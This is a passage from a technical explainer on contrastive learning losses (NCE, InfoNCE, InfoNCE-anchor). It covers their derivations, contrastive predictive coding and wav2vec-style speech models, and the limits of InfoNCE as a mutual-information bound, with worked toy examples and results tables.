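The scores form a table with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. This table is the product of two matrices, one holding the v vectors and the other the u vectors, and in this sense word2vec factorises the table of log ratios. The factorisation is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every score to vary independently. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words and their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers, so the vectors could only approximate the table. In that case, training gives more weight to accuracy on frequent pairs.

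They also skipped the vectors and computed the log ratios directly from word counts, subtracting ln k and replacing negative entries with zero. This table came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of the word2vec objective, while vectors of length 1,000 missed it by 6 to 7.4%. But a more accurate density ratio does not guarantee better features. On grammatical analogies ("good is to best as smart is to what?"), accuracy reached 62.7% with the vectors and 46.6% with the table. On a mixed set of analogies, the table did better, 65.5% to 61.9%.

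### From two classes to N candidates

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained a language model with a vocabulary of 793,471 words. Their classifier received one real word together with many noise words and had to pick the real one, whereas binary NCE decides for each word separately whether it is real or noise. They expected this to work better because a softmax makes each candidate's probability depend on all the scores, so each update adjusts the scores jointly. After one pass through the data, the new loss gave a perplexity of 60, against 97 for binary NCE. After 50 passes, the perplexities were 43.7 and 46.1.

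Van den Oord and colleagues applied this loss to speech and images and named it *InfoNCE*. An image has no vocabulary to sum over, and nobody can write down p(x) for images. But any other image in the dataset can serve as a sample from p(x), so they used real data as negatives and, like word2vec, left out the correction.

The derivation starts with how a candidate set comes about. Take a context c and choose a position d at random from 1 to N. Draw x_d, the positive, from p(x|c), and draw the other N − 1 candidates independently from p(x). If the positive is at position i, the density of the whole set is

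p(x₁, …, x_N | d = i, c) = p(xᵢ|c) ∏_{l≠i} p(x_l)

All positions are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

P(d = i | x₁, …, x_N, c) = p(xᵢ|c) ∏_{l≠i} p(x_l) / Σⱼ [p(xⱼ|c) ∏_{l≠j} p(x_l)]

Now divide the numerator and the denominator by p(x₁) p(x₂) … p(x_N). In each term everything cancels except the one factor that the product left out:

P(d = i | x₁, …, x_N, c) = r(xᵢ, c) / Σⱼ r(xⱼ, c)

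The InfoNCE loss is the cross-entropy of a softmax classifier for this task:

L_N = −E [ln (exp(s(x_d, c)) / Σⱼ exp(s(xⱼ, c)))]

Cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities, so for the best s the softmax equals the posterior for every candidate set. Dividing the probabilities of two candidates gives

exp(s(xᵢ, c)) / exp(s(xⱼ, c)) = r(xᵢ, c) / r(xⱼ, c)

Hence exp(s)/r takes the same value for every x, though it may change with the context:

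exp(s(x, c)) = a(c) p(x|c) / p(x), for some a(c) > 0

This optimum does not depend on N, but N limits the lower bound on mutual information that the loss provides, ln N − L_N. If the negatives come from another distribution q, the same steps give p(x|c)/q(x). Jozefowicz and colleagues therefore subtracted ln p_n(x) from the score during training to recover a language model.

In the toy example, let the context be A and the candidates A, B, C and D. Candidate A has a ratio of 2.8 and the others 0.4 each, so A is the positive with probability

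2.8 / (2.8 + 3 × 0.4) = 2.8 / 4 = 0.7

and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best classifier has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats if A was the positive and 2.303 if it was one of the others. Negatives can also match the context by chance. If the candidates are A, A, B and C, each A gets 2.8/6.4 = 0.4375, and no classifier can tell which one really came with the context.

Papers use "critic" for different quantities. Here it means s, which can be negative and estimates a log ratio. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) uses the word in the same way. Van den Oord and colleagues write the loss with a positive score f = exp(s), so their formula has no exponentials. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) uses "critic" for both quantities. If a paper's loss exponentiates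 the score, the score estimates a log ratio rather than the ratio itself.

### The free factor

The factor a(c) can take any positive value because adding the same number to all scores for a context leaves the softmax unchanged. Suppose every score for context A in the toy example goes up by 3. A mismatched pair in context A then scores −0.92 + 3 = 2.08, which is higher than the 1.03 of a matching pair in context B. The InfoNCE loss does not change. Scores from InfoNCE can therefore rank candidates for one context, but they need not be comparable between contexts.

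Unlike InfoNCE, binary NCE classifies each pair on its own, so adding a constant to the correct scores raises the loss, as in the Gaussian example. In the toy example, with equal numbers of real and decoy pairs, adding 1 to the correct scores raises the average loss from 0.588 to 0.686 nats.

One can estimate the factor after training, as Zheng and colleagues do, by averaging exp(s) over negatives:

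E [exp(s(x, c))] = a(c) ∫ p(x) (p(x|c) / p(x)) dx = a(c)

Dividing exp(s) by this average gives the ratio itself, provided the critic is close to optimal and there are enough negatives to include the rare ones with large ratios. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues instead remove the freedom during training by adding the option that none of the candidates is the positive.

### When each loss gives the right answer

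The free factor is also an advantage because the critic does not have to learn it. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed this for models of the form exp(s(x, c))/Z(c). The N-way loss, which they call the *ranking* loss, is consistent for any number of negatives, even one, as long as some setting of the parameters gives the true conditional distribution. The binary loss also requires Z(c) to be the same in every context for that setting. A model can meet this requirement by learning an offset for each context, but a language model would need an enormous number of them.

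Their counterexample has two contexts and two outcomes. The model gives the pair (x₁, c₁) the weight θ₁ and the other three pairs the weight θ₂, with true values of 1 and 3:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | weight 1, probability 1/4 | weight 3, probability 3/4 | 4 |
| c₂ | weight 3, probability 1/2 | weight 3, probability 1/2 | 6 |

With equally common contexts and uniform noise, minimizing the binary loss fits each weight to the probabilities themselves, up to one constant for the whole table. This makes θ₁ proportional to 1/4. But θ₂ represents three probabilities, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, so it becomes proportional to their average, 7/12. The estimated odds of x₁ against x₂ in the first context are then 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3, however much data there is. The ranking loss compares outcomes only within a context, so θ₂ = 3θ₁ fits both contexts, giving odds of 1 to 3 in the first and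 even odds in the second.

The problem also arises outside language. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Multivariate Point Processes* (2020), which is about predicting when events will happen, reports that earlier work with the binary loss needed a separate model of the normalising constant and performed worse.

With a flexible network the theoretical advantage may not matter. Ma and Collins trained recurrent language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, with 1,600 negatives per word. They also tried a penalty that pushes Z(c) towards 1. The table gives the perplexities:

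| Network | binary | ranking | binary with penalty | ranking with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 104.8 | 110.6 | 104.8 | 105.4 |
| medium | 81.5 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 79.8 |
| large | 75.9 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 75.0 |

Without the penalty, the binary loss was better at every size. Ma and Collins infer that the networks were flexible enough to keep Z(c) nearly constant anyway. They conclude that the ranking loss is better with the penalty, but this holds only for the two larger networks. Jozefowicz and colleagues found the N-way loss better on a far larger dataset, so the evidence from language modelling is mixed. The case for the ranking loss is clearest when the critic is too simple to learn an offset for every context.

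### A batch supplies its own negatives

Drawing and encoding N − 1 new negatives for every context would be expensive. Jozefowicz and colleagues shared 8,192 noise words among the 2,560 real words in each training step, which cut the computation for the output layer about a hundredfold. Most contrastive methods go further and draw no separate negatives at all. They take a batch of N real pairs and use each item's partner as a negative for all the others:

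```
# X: N samples; C: their N contexts; x_i belongs to c_i
U = encode_x(X)                        # N vectors, one per row
V = encode_c(C)                        # N vectors, one per row
S = V @ transpose(U)                   # S[i, j] = s(x_j, c_i)
labels = [1, 2, ..., N]                # the right answer for row i is column i

loss_c = cross_entropy(S, labels)              # for each c, which x?
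loss_x = cross_entropy(transpose(S), labels)   # for each x, which c?

loss = loss_c                          # one direction
loss = (loss_c + loss_x) / 2           # or the symmetric form
```

The function `cross_entropy` applies a softmax to each row and averages −ln of the probability at the labelled column. With N = 256, the network encodes 512 items and computes 65,536 scores from them, so each context gets 255 negatives for some extra multiplications. If the pairs in the batch are independent, then x_j, which came with c_j, is a sample from p(x) that is independent of c_i. Two clips from the same recording would break this condition.

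The loss in the first direction is the InfoNCE loss derived above. The second direction fixes x and treats the contexts as candidates. By the same derivation, its optimum is p(c|x)/p(c), which is again r(x, c), times a free factor b(x) that now depends on x. CLIP, a widely used model that learns from images and their captions, averages the two losses, as the pseudocode in *Enhancing CLIP Conceptual Embedding through Knowledge Distillation* (2024) and the formulas in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) show. It therefore learns both to find the caption for an image and to find the image for a caption.

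Averaging also removes most of the freedom in the scores. A critic that is optimal in both directions satisfies both exp(s) = a(c) r(x, c) and exp(s) = b(x) r(x, c), so a(c) = b(x). If every x can occur in every context, a(c) and b(x) must equal the same constant. In the toy example, raising all scores for context A by 3 did not change the loss in the first direction. In the second direction, with x = B and one candidate context of each kind, the same change gives context A a weight of 0.4e³ = 8.03, compared with 2.8 for context B. The probability of the matching context falls from 0.7 to 0.24, so the loss rises.

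## Contrastive predictive coding: architecture, training and first results

InfoNCE needs many samples x that go with a context c. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) takes both from the same recording. The context c summarises the signal up to some moment, and the positive sample x is what comes a little later. Van den Oord and colleagues tested the method on speech, images and text. They also added it to a reinforcement learning agent, which improved in four of five games.

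### One clip, from waveform to loss

Take a clip of speech with 20,480 samples, which lasts 1.28 seconds at 16 kHz. Three trainable parts process it in turn:

| Part | Output for the clip |
|---|---|
| encoder (five convolutional layers) | 128 vectors z_t of 512 numbers, one every 10 ms |
| recurrent network | 128 vectors c_t of 256 numbers |
| matrices W₁ to W₁₂ | 12 predictions of 512 numbers for each c_t |

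A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. Here each layer moves its filters several positions at a time, a distance called the stride. With strides of 5, 4, 2, 2 and 2, the encoder produces one vector for every 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 samples, or 10 ms. With these strides and filters 10, 8, 4, 4 and 4 positions wide, each vector z_t depends on 465 samples, about 29 ms of sound, so neighbouring vectors cover overlapping stretches of sound.

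The recurrent network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes the vectors in order and computes each new state from the previous state and the next z_t. Its state at step t is the context c_t, which can therefore contain information about any earlier part of the clip and the current step, but not about later steps.

To predict k steps ahead, CPC multiplies c_t by a matrix W_k, with a separate matrix for each k. The score of a candidate is its dot product with this prediction:

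s_k(x_{t+k}, c_t) = z_{t+k}ᵀ W_k c_t

The candidates are the true z_{t+k} and a number of vectors z_j from elsewhere in the batch, and the loss is InfoNCE:

−ln [exp(z_{t+k}ᵀ W_k c_t) / Σⱼ exp(z_jᵀ W_k c_t)]

Each training step averages this loss over positions t and distances k, then adjusts the matrices, the GRU and the encoder together. The speech model trained for about 300,000 steps on eight processors. At each step, each processor used eight clips and drew its negatives from those clips.

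After training, the matrices W_k are no longer needed, and a later task can use either z_t or c_t. Van den Oord and colleagues recommend c_t where the past helps, as in speech recognition, where the 29 ms of audio that z_t covers may not be enough to identify a sound. Where no extra context is needed, z_t may be better. To get a single vector per recording or image, one can average either over all positions. However, Cruz Blandón and Räsänen (2020), in *Analysis of Predictive Coding Models for Phonemic Representation Learning in Small Datasets*, found no notable difference between the two at telling speech sounds apart.

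### Why predict representations, and why several steps ahead

CPC never generates a waveform. The future sound affects the loss only through z_{t+k}, so the encoder can leave out anything that does not help distinguish the true future from the negatives, such as noise that cancels from the density ratio. The loss therefore requires less information than reconstructing the waveform would, although the vectors are not particularly compact in the speech model, where z_t has 512 numbers for 465 samples.

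Predicting a learned target brings back the problem that Becker and Hinton had with plain agreement. If CPC minimised the squared distance between the predicted and the actual z_{t+k}, a constant output would give zero loss. CPC avoids this through its contrastive loss, as the review *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) explains. If all vectors are the same, all N candidates get the same score and the loss is ln N, which is no better than guessing. *Autoregressive predictive coding* (APC), a related method, avoids the problem by predicting ordinary acoustic features, which training can't change.

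The distance k affects which features are worth learning. Sound is smooth over a few milliseconds, so a network can predict the next step by continuing the local shape of the wave. That detail is of little use for predicting a tenth of a second ahead, but the speaker's voice and intonation are mostly still the same by then. Predicting further ahead therefore favours features that change slowly. Van den Oord and colleagues give phonemes, the objects in an image and the story line of a book as other examples. The task also gets harder with distance, and in their speech model the true future outscored the negatives less and less often as k went from 1 to 20.

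### Images as a sequence of rows

For images, CPC treats the top as the past and the bottom as the future. It cuts an image of 256 × 256 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each 64 pixels wide and overlapping its neighbours by 32. A ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, turns each patch separately into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A second convolutional network then computes the contexts from the rows above, and the matrices W_k predict the patches up to five rows further down.

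Here, too, a network could solve the task using only local detail, such as whether a straight line continues from one patch into the next. To make this harder, the training procedure converts the images to greyscale. It also takes a random 60 by 60 pixel crop of each patch and pads it back to full size, so the patches no longer line up exactly.

### What the first models learned

The speech model trained on 100 hours of audiobooks read by 251 people. Van den Oord and colleagues then froze it and trained linear probes on c_t. One probe had to identify the phone (the speech sound) at each moment, out of 41, and the other had to identify the speaker. They compared CPC with the same network before any training, with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a standard hand-designed summary of the sound spectrum, and with the same network trained on the labels:

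| | Phone accuracy | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| MFCCs | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| CPC | 64.6% | 97.4% |
| Supervised network | 74.6% | 98.5% |

A probe with one hidden layer raised phone accuracy to 72.5%, so most of the ten-point gap to supervised training came from information that the vector contained but a linear classifier couldn't use. The same 256 numbers contained information about both the speech sounds and the speaker's voice.

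On ImageNet, a linear probe on the average of CPC's 49 patch vectors got the right label on its first guess for 48.7% of the images (top-1 accuracy). The best earlier method with a similar ResNet, which learned by colouring greyscale images, had reached 39.6%. The right label was among the probe's five best guesses for 73.6% of the images (top-5 accuracy), compared with 69.3% for a network trained on four earlier tasks together.

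For text, the encoder turned each sentence into a vector of 2,400 numbers, and a GRU predicted up to three sentences ahead in a collection of books. The comparison was with skip-thought vectors, which come from a model that generates the neighbouring sentences word by word. The accuracies are for five sentence classification tasks:

| Task | CPC | Skip-thought | Skip-thought, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
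| Film reviews | 76.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Product reviews | 80.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| Subjectivity | 91.2% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| Opinion polarity | 87.7% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Question type | 96.8% | 91.4% | – |

CPC performed about as well as the original skip-thought vectors, except that it was clearly better at classifying question types. It did worse than the improved version of skip-thought on all four tasks with figures to compare. Its main advantage was speed, since it did not have to generate words. Of the three cases, CPC did worst on text. This fits the argument for the method, because a sentence has much less irrelevant detail than a waveform or an image.

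### What the ablations teach

In an ablation, researchers change one part of a method and train it again to see how much that part mattered. Van den Oord and colleagues did this for the number of steps that the speech model predicts:

| Steps predicted | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone accuracy | 28.5% | 57.6% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 63.8% |

Training the network to predict two steps barely improved on the 27.6% accuracy of the untrained network. A likely reason is that the windows overlap. The window of z_{t+1} shares 305 of its 465 samples with that of z_t, the window of z_{t+2} shares 145, and the window of z_{t+3} shares none. A model that predicts only two steps can therefore recognise every positive from sound it has already received. With four steps, half of the positives contain only new sound, and the accuracy doubles. The small drop from 12 steps to 16 may be chance,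 as there is only one figure for each setting.

The other ablation changed where the negatives come from:

| Source of the negatives | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clips by various speakers, including the current clip | 64.6% |
| Clips by various speakers, without the current clip | 57.3% |
| Clips by the same speaker, including the current clip | 65.5% |
| Clips by the same speaker, without the current clip | 64.6% |
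| The current clip only | 65.2% |

The only bad choice is to take all the negatives from other clips by various speakers. The positive is then often the only candidate with the right voice and background noise, so the network can identify it without recognizing the sound being spoken. If some negatives come from the same speaker, the voice alone no longer identifies the positive. The optimum for negatives drawn from a distribution q, p(x|c)/q(x), implies the same, because any feature equally common in the positives and in q cancels.

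The other four settings lie within a point of each other, too close to rank on this evidence. The ablation measured phone accuracy but not speaker accuracy. Drawing negatives from a single speaker might well lower speaker accuracy, because it removes the reason to encode the voice.

### CPC v2 on images

Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, kept the objective and changed nearly everything around it. Their version, CPC v2, raised the accuracy of the linear probe on ImageNet from 48.7% to 71.5%. They added the changes one at a time and measured the gains on a separate set of images:

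| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Deeper and wider network | 5 |
| Patches of 80 pixels instead of 64 | 2 |
| Layer normalisation | 2 |
| Predicting upwards as well as downwards | 2 |
| Predicting sideways as well | 2.5 |
| Removing two of the three colour channels at random | 3 |
| Further distortion of each patch (rotation, shearing, colour changes) | 4.5 |

The changes in the last two rows, which together add 7.5 points, make the patches differ in superficial ways, so that the network can't match them by colour or by continuing lines. The rule about normalisation has a similar purpose. *Batch normalisation*, a common way to speed up training, rescales each activation by its mean and variance over the whole batch. It harmed the large CPC models, and Hénaff and colleagues suspect that it leaks information, because each patch's vector then depends slightly on all the others, including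 the one to be predicted. *Layer normalisation* avoids this by rescaling each patch's activations separately.

The final network is also much larger, with 305 million parameters compared with 28 million for the original. CPC v2 reached 63.8% with a standard ResNet-50, which has 24 million parameters, so about two thirds of the improvement did not need a larger network.

Their main interest was in learning from few labels. They put a second network on top of the CPC features, trained it on part of the ImageNet labels and then fine-tuned the whole. The comparison is with the best network they could train from pixels on the same labels:

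| Share of labels | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy from pixels | 23.1% | 62.5% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Top-1 accuracy with CPC v2 | 52.7% | 73.1% | 81.2% | 83.4% |

CPC v2 with half of the labels outperformed supervised training with all of them. The combined CPC network has over 500 million parameters, compared with about 60 million for the supervised one. This difference in size does not explain the result, because the large network reached only 80.3% when Hénaff and colleagues trained it from pixels on all the labels.

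Most later contrastive methods for images compared altered copies of a whole image instead of using a grid of patches. Speech researchers kept training models to predict one part of a signal from another for longer than image researchers did.

### From CPC to wav2vec 2.0

The first successors in speech, including a modified CPC and wav2vec, kept the task of predicting the future. Wav2vec replaced the recurrent network with convolutions. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) made a larger change by hiding parts of the clip and having the model fill them in.

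As in CPC, a convolutional encoder turns the waveform into vectors, here one every 20 ms. Training hides about half of these vectors by replacing them with a placeholder, in stretches averaging 300 ms. A Transformer, the type of network used in language models, computes a context for each hidden position from the whole clip, including the part after that position. The positive is the hidden vector after *quantisation*, which rounds it to one of at most 102,400 learned codes. The negatives are 100 codes from other hidden positions in the same clip, as in the last row of the CPC ablation. The score is the cosine of the angle between context and code, divided by 0.1. A second loss encourages the model to use all the codes.

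Baevski and colleagues trained the model on 53,200 hours of unlabelled audiobooks and fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings). It then got 4.8% of the words wrong on clear recordings and 8.2% on more difficult ones. With 960 hours of transcripts, the error rates were 1.8% and 3.3%, compared with 2.1% and 4.6% for the same network trained without the unlabelled audio. The ten-minute result also relied on a language model trained on a lot of text, which helped to choose between similar-sounding words. A better language model alone reduced the error rate of a smaller version of the speech model from 9.1% to 6.9%.

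Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *SUPERB*, put the whole line through the same tests, with frozen models and simple classifiers on top:

| Model | Parameters | Phone error | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| modified CPC | 1.8 million | 42.5% | 39.6% |
| wav2vec | 33 million | 31.6% | 56.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 95 million | 5.7% | 75.2% |
| HuBERT Base | 95 million | 5.4% | 81.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317 million | 4.8% | 86.1% |
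| HuBERT Large | 317 million | 3.5% | 90.3% |

These figures are not comparable with those of the 2018 experiments because the tasks and recordings are different. The CPC model is also much smaller than the others. But size and masking do not guarantee good features. Mockingjay, a Transformer with 85 million parameters that reconstructs masked acoustic features, had a phone error rate of 70.2%.

### Did the contrastive loss fall behind?

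HuBERT, the strongest model in that comparison, does not use negative examples. Before training, it groups short stretches of audio into clusters, and the Transformer then learns to predict the cluster of each masked stretch. The first round of training uses 100 clusters of MFCCs. The second trains a new network, using clusters of the features that the first network learned.

Huo and Dunbar (2025) point out in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* that HuBERT's formula is still a softmax over scores. wav2vec 2.0 sums over the positive and 100 sampled negatives, while HuBERT sums over all the clusters. Language models had turned to NCE because their vocabularies were too large to sum over, but HuBERT's vocabulary of clusters is small enough that it doesn't need sampling.

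To find out whether this difference matters, Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT with its own loss and with the contrastive one, for two rounds each. They measured how strongly each layer's output correlated with the phonemes, words and speakers in the recordings. The second round strengthened the correlation with phonemes and words in the last layers and weakened the correlation with speakers. The choice of loss had no comparable effect. Longer training did not cause the change between rounds, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds together still resembled the first-round models. Huo and Dunbar tested only the smaller model size, and other measures might show a difference between the losses.

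Yeh, Bell and Tang (2026), in *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding*, reached a similar conclusion about the loss with different tests. They kept the architecture fixed and trained each model on 360 hours of speech. Their own method improves on HuBERT by learning the clusters together with the network. Lower is better in every column:

| Task and loss | Phone error | Speaker verification error | Pitch error |
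|---|---|---|---|
| masked, contrastive | 12.4% | 20.2% | 24.4 Hz |
| masked, HuBERT | 12.6% | 18.3% | 23.4 Hz |
| masked, their method | 11.3% | 14.4% | 20.9 Hz |
| future, their method | 15.5% | 13.6% | 20.5 Hz |

The contrastive loss matched HuBERT's on phones and was somewhat worse on speaker and pitch. The last two rows compare CPC's original task, predicting the future, with masking. Masking was clearly better for phones, plausibly because the sounds on both sides help to identify a hidden one. Predicting the future was slightly better for speaker and pitch, and it is the natural choice for a system that has to transcribe speech as it arrives. HuBERT's lead over CPC therefore comes more from the Transformer, the masking and the repeated clustering than from dropping negative samples.

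Much of the newer work nevertheless uses no negatives. In *self-distillation*, one network predicts the output of a second network, whose weights are a moving average of the first's. *SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) combines this with clusters that update during training. The model trains in one day on 16 processors, whereas HuBERT takes a week, and language models trained on speech alone work better with its features than with those of wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. Another method, BEST-RQ, keeps HuBERT's objective but never updates the codes it predicts. Researchers are still developing it, most recently in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026).

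The contrastive version is still used at the largest scale. For *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with about 6.5 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of speech, again with 100 negatives from the same clip. After fine-tuning on transcripts, the system covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. In one evaluation of 1,570 languages, it got at most one character in ten wrong for 78% of them. It met that standard for only 195 of the 546 languages with less than ten hours of transcripts.

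On a test with 102 languages, its average character error was 6.2%. The best version of Google's Universal Speech Model, which uses BEST-RQ and nearly three times as much unlabelled audio, had an error of 6.5%. Keren and colleagues attribute their lead largely to the size of the encoder. Their three-billion-parameter version, closer in size to Google's two billion, had an error of 6.7%, so the comparison does not show that either loss is better.

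CPC in its original form survives in research on how infants learn language, where predicting the future from the past is more realistic than filling in gaps with hindsight. Cruz Blandón and Räsänen trained it on small amounts of conversation, about 25 hours of French and 2.5 hours of Mandarin. They used the ABX test, which takes two recordings of one syllable and one of a similar syllable, such as "bat", "bat" and "bet", and counts an error if the representations of the matching pair are further apart. With recordings from different speakers, the error rates were:

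| | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 21.1% | 14.6% |
| APC | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| CPC | 17.5% | 11.8% |

CPC came close to these results after a single pass through the data. Its loss kept falling for many more passes, but the error rate hardly changed. In APC, the loss and the error rate fell together, with a correlation of 0.99 or more in both languages. In six CPC runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to 0.92, so in some runs the error rate rose slightly as the loss fell.

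## The mutual-information bound and its limits

Van den Oord and colleagues pointed out that the InfoNCE loss also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a context and its positive:

I(x; c) ≥ ln N − L_N

For example, if a model has a loss of 2 nats with 128 candidates, the mutual information is at least ln 128 − 2 ≈ 2.85 nats. In CPC the scores depend on the signal only through z_{t+k} and c_t, so the bound applies to the information that these two representations share. That can't exceed the information shared by the signals. Lowering the loss raises the bound, which was part of the original argument for the method. Many researchers have since used InfoNCE simply to estimate mutual information.

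### A short proof

Let X be the set of N candidates for a context c, with the positive at position d, and let r̄ be the average of their density ratios:

r̄(X, c) = (1/N) Σⱼ r(xⱼ, c)

The best critic gives the positive a probability of r(x_d, c) / (N r̄(X, c)). The average of ln r over real pairs is the mutual information, so for this critic

ln N − L_N = E[ln (r(x_d, c) / r̄(X, c))] = I(x; c) − E[ln r̄(X, c)]

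It remains to show that the last term is never negative. All positions are equally likely, so the density of the candidate set given the context is

p(X|c) = (1/N) Σᵢ p(xᵢ|c) ∏_{l≠i} p(x_l) = r̄(X, c) p(x₁) … p(x_N)

To someone who doesn't know the context, the candidates are N independent draws from p(x), including the positive. Hence p(X) = p(x₁) … p(x_N) and r̄ = p(X|c) / p(X). The average of its logarithm is therefore I(X; c), the mutual information between the unlabelled candidate set and the context, and

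ln N − L_N = I(x; c) − I(X; c) ≤ I(x; c)

Any other critic has a higher loss and a lower value of ln N − L_N, so the bound holds for every critic.

The same formula gives the ceiling of ln N. Since no ratio is negative, r̄ is at least r(x_d, c)/N, so the logarithm of r(x_d, c)/r̄ can't exceed ln N. The best value of ln N − L_N is also the information that the candidates and the context together carry about the position d, which can't exceed ln N nats because d is one of N equally likely positions.

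The proof assumes that the negatives are drawn from p(x). If they come from another distribution q, it shows only that ln N − L_N is at most I(x; c) + KL(p ‖ q), so ln N − L_N can exceed the mutual information when the negatives are easy to recognise.

The 2018 derivation approximated the sum of the negatives' ratios by its expected value, N − 1. Because the logarithm is concave, this overstates the loss, and a bound for the overstated loss does not automatically hold for the real one. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first full proof of the bound, for batches in which each item's partner serves as a negative for the others. *Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Song and Ermon, 2020) proved it for negatives drawn independently of the batch.

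### How loose the bound is

In the toy example, the density ratio is 2.8 for a match and 0.4 for a mismatch. With N = 2, there is one positive and one negative, which gives four cases:

| Ratio of the positive | Ratio of the negative | Probability | Loss of the best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.175 | 0.693 |
| 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.134 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.075 | 2.079 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.693 |

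The average loss is 0.503 nats, so the best possible value of the bound is 0.693 − 0.503 = 0.190 nats. (The approximation from 2018 would put the loss at 0.590.) The bound is less than half the mutual information, which is 0.446 nats, even though the mutual information is well below the ceiling of 0.693. The missing 0.256 nats are I(X; c). If the two candidates are A and B, for instance, the context is more likely to be A or B than C or D, but this doesn't help identify the positive.

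More candidates reduce the gap:

| N | Ceiling ln N | Best value of the bound | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.190 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.311 | 0.446 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 0.378 | 0.446 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 0.437 | 0.446 |

The bound is never exact for finite N unless the mutual information is zero, because I(X; c) is zero only if every ratio is 1.

The ceiling matters more when the mutual information is large. Certifying 20 nats requires at least e²⁰ candidates, or about 485 million. Even weakly correlated vectors can have this much mutual information if they have enough coordinates. Song and Ermon consider two Gaussian vectors with 1,000 coordinates each, where matching coordinates have a correlation of 0.2. The vectors' mutual information is −500 ln(1 − 0.2²) = 20.4 nats. One of the largest candidate sets used for image models at the time had about 65,536 members, which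 gives a ceiling of 11.1 nats.

The number of candidates, N, can differ between training and measurement. Poole and colleagues note that small batches are enough to fit the best critic, since it doesn't depend on N. But evaluating the bound requires a large batch to estimate a large mutual information accurately.

### What InfoNCE estimates instead

Ryu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on estimating mutual information, identify a quantity for which the InfoNCE bound is tight. The ordinary *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two distributions by averaging the KL divergence from each one to their equal mixture. The K-way version does the same for K distributions. Here K is the number of candidates N, and the distributions are the possible densities of the candidate set, one for each position of the positive:

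(1/N) Σᵢ KL( p(X|d = i, c) ‖ p(X|c) )

Averaged over contexts, this is the information about the position d from the proof above. InfoNCE reaches it exactly when exp(s) is proportional to the density ratio. Ryu and colleagues therefore argue against treating InfoNCE as an estimator of mutual information at all.

They also state that if the true divergence is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. Both figures are wrong because the proof applies Jensen's inequality for the logarithm in the wrong direction. In one counterexample, c is one of four equally likely symbols and x always equals c, so the mutual information is 2 bits. The positive has a ratio of 4, and each negative has a ratio of 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If M negatives match the context, the loss is log₂(1 + M) bits. With 4 candidates the loss averages 0.68 bits, so InfoNCE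 reaches log₂ 4 − 0.68 = 1.32 bits. With 64 candidates it reaches about 1.97. The error does not affect their main result, and InfoNCE still falls short of 2 bits in both cases.

### InfoNCE-anchor

A critic can also provide an estimate of mutual information without the bound. Mutual information is the average of ln r over real pairs, so if the score s equals ln r, averaging s over those pairs gives a *plug-in* estimate. A critic trained with InfoNCE is unsuitable for this because the free factor a(c) adds an unknown ln a(c) to every score.

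*InfoNCE-anchor*, the loss with which Ryu and colleagues remove this factor, adds the answer "none of the candidates". During training, all N candidates are negatives with probability ν/(N + ν), and otherwise one of them is the positive, with each position equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the correct probabilities are

P(d = i | X, c) = r(xᵢ, c) / (ν + Σⱼ r(xⱼ, c))

P(none | X, c) = ν / (ν + Σⱼ r(xⱼ, c))

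The model uses the same formulas with exp(s) in place of r. Because ν is fixed, multiplying every exp(s) by the same factor now changes the probabilities, so only the correct ratio is optimal. In the toy example with context A, candidates A, B, C and D, and ν = 1, the ratios add up to 4, so candidate A should get 2.8/5 = 0.56 and "none" should get 0.2. If every score is too high by 1, these become 0.64 and 0.08, and the loss rises. With ν = 0 the loss is InfoNCE, and with N = 1 it is binary NCE with ν noise samples per data sample.

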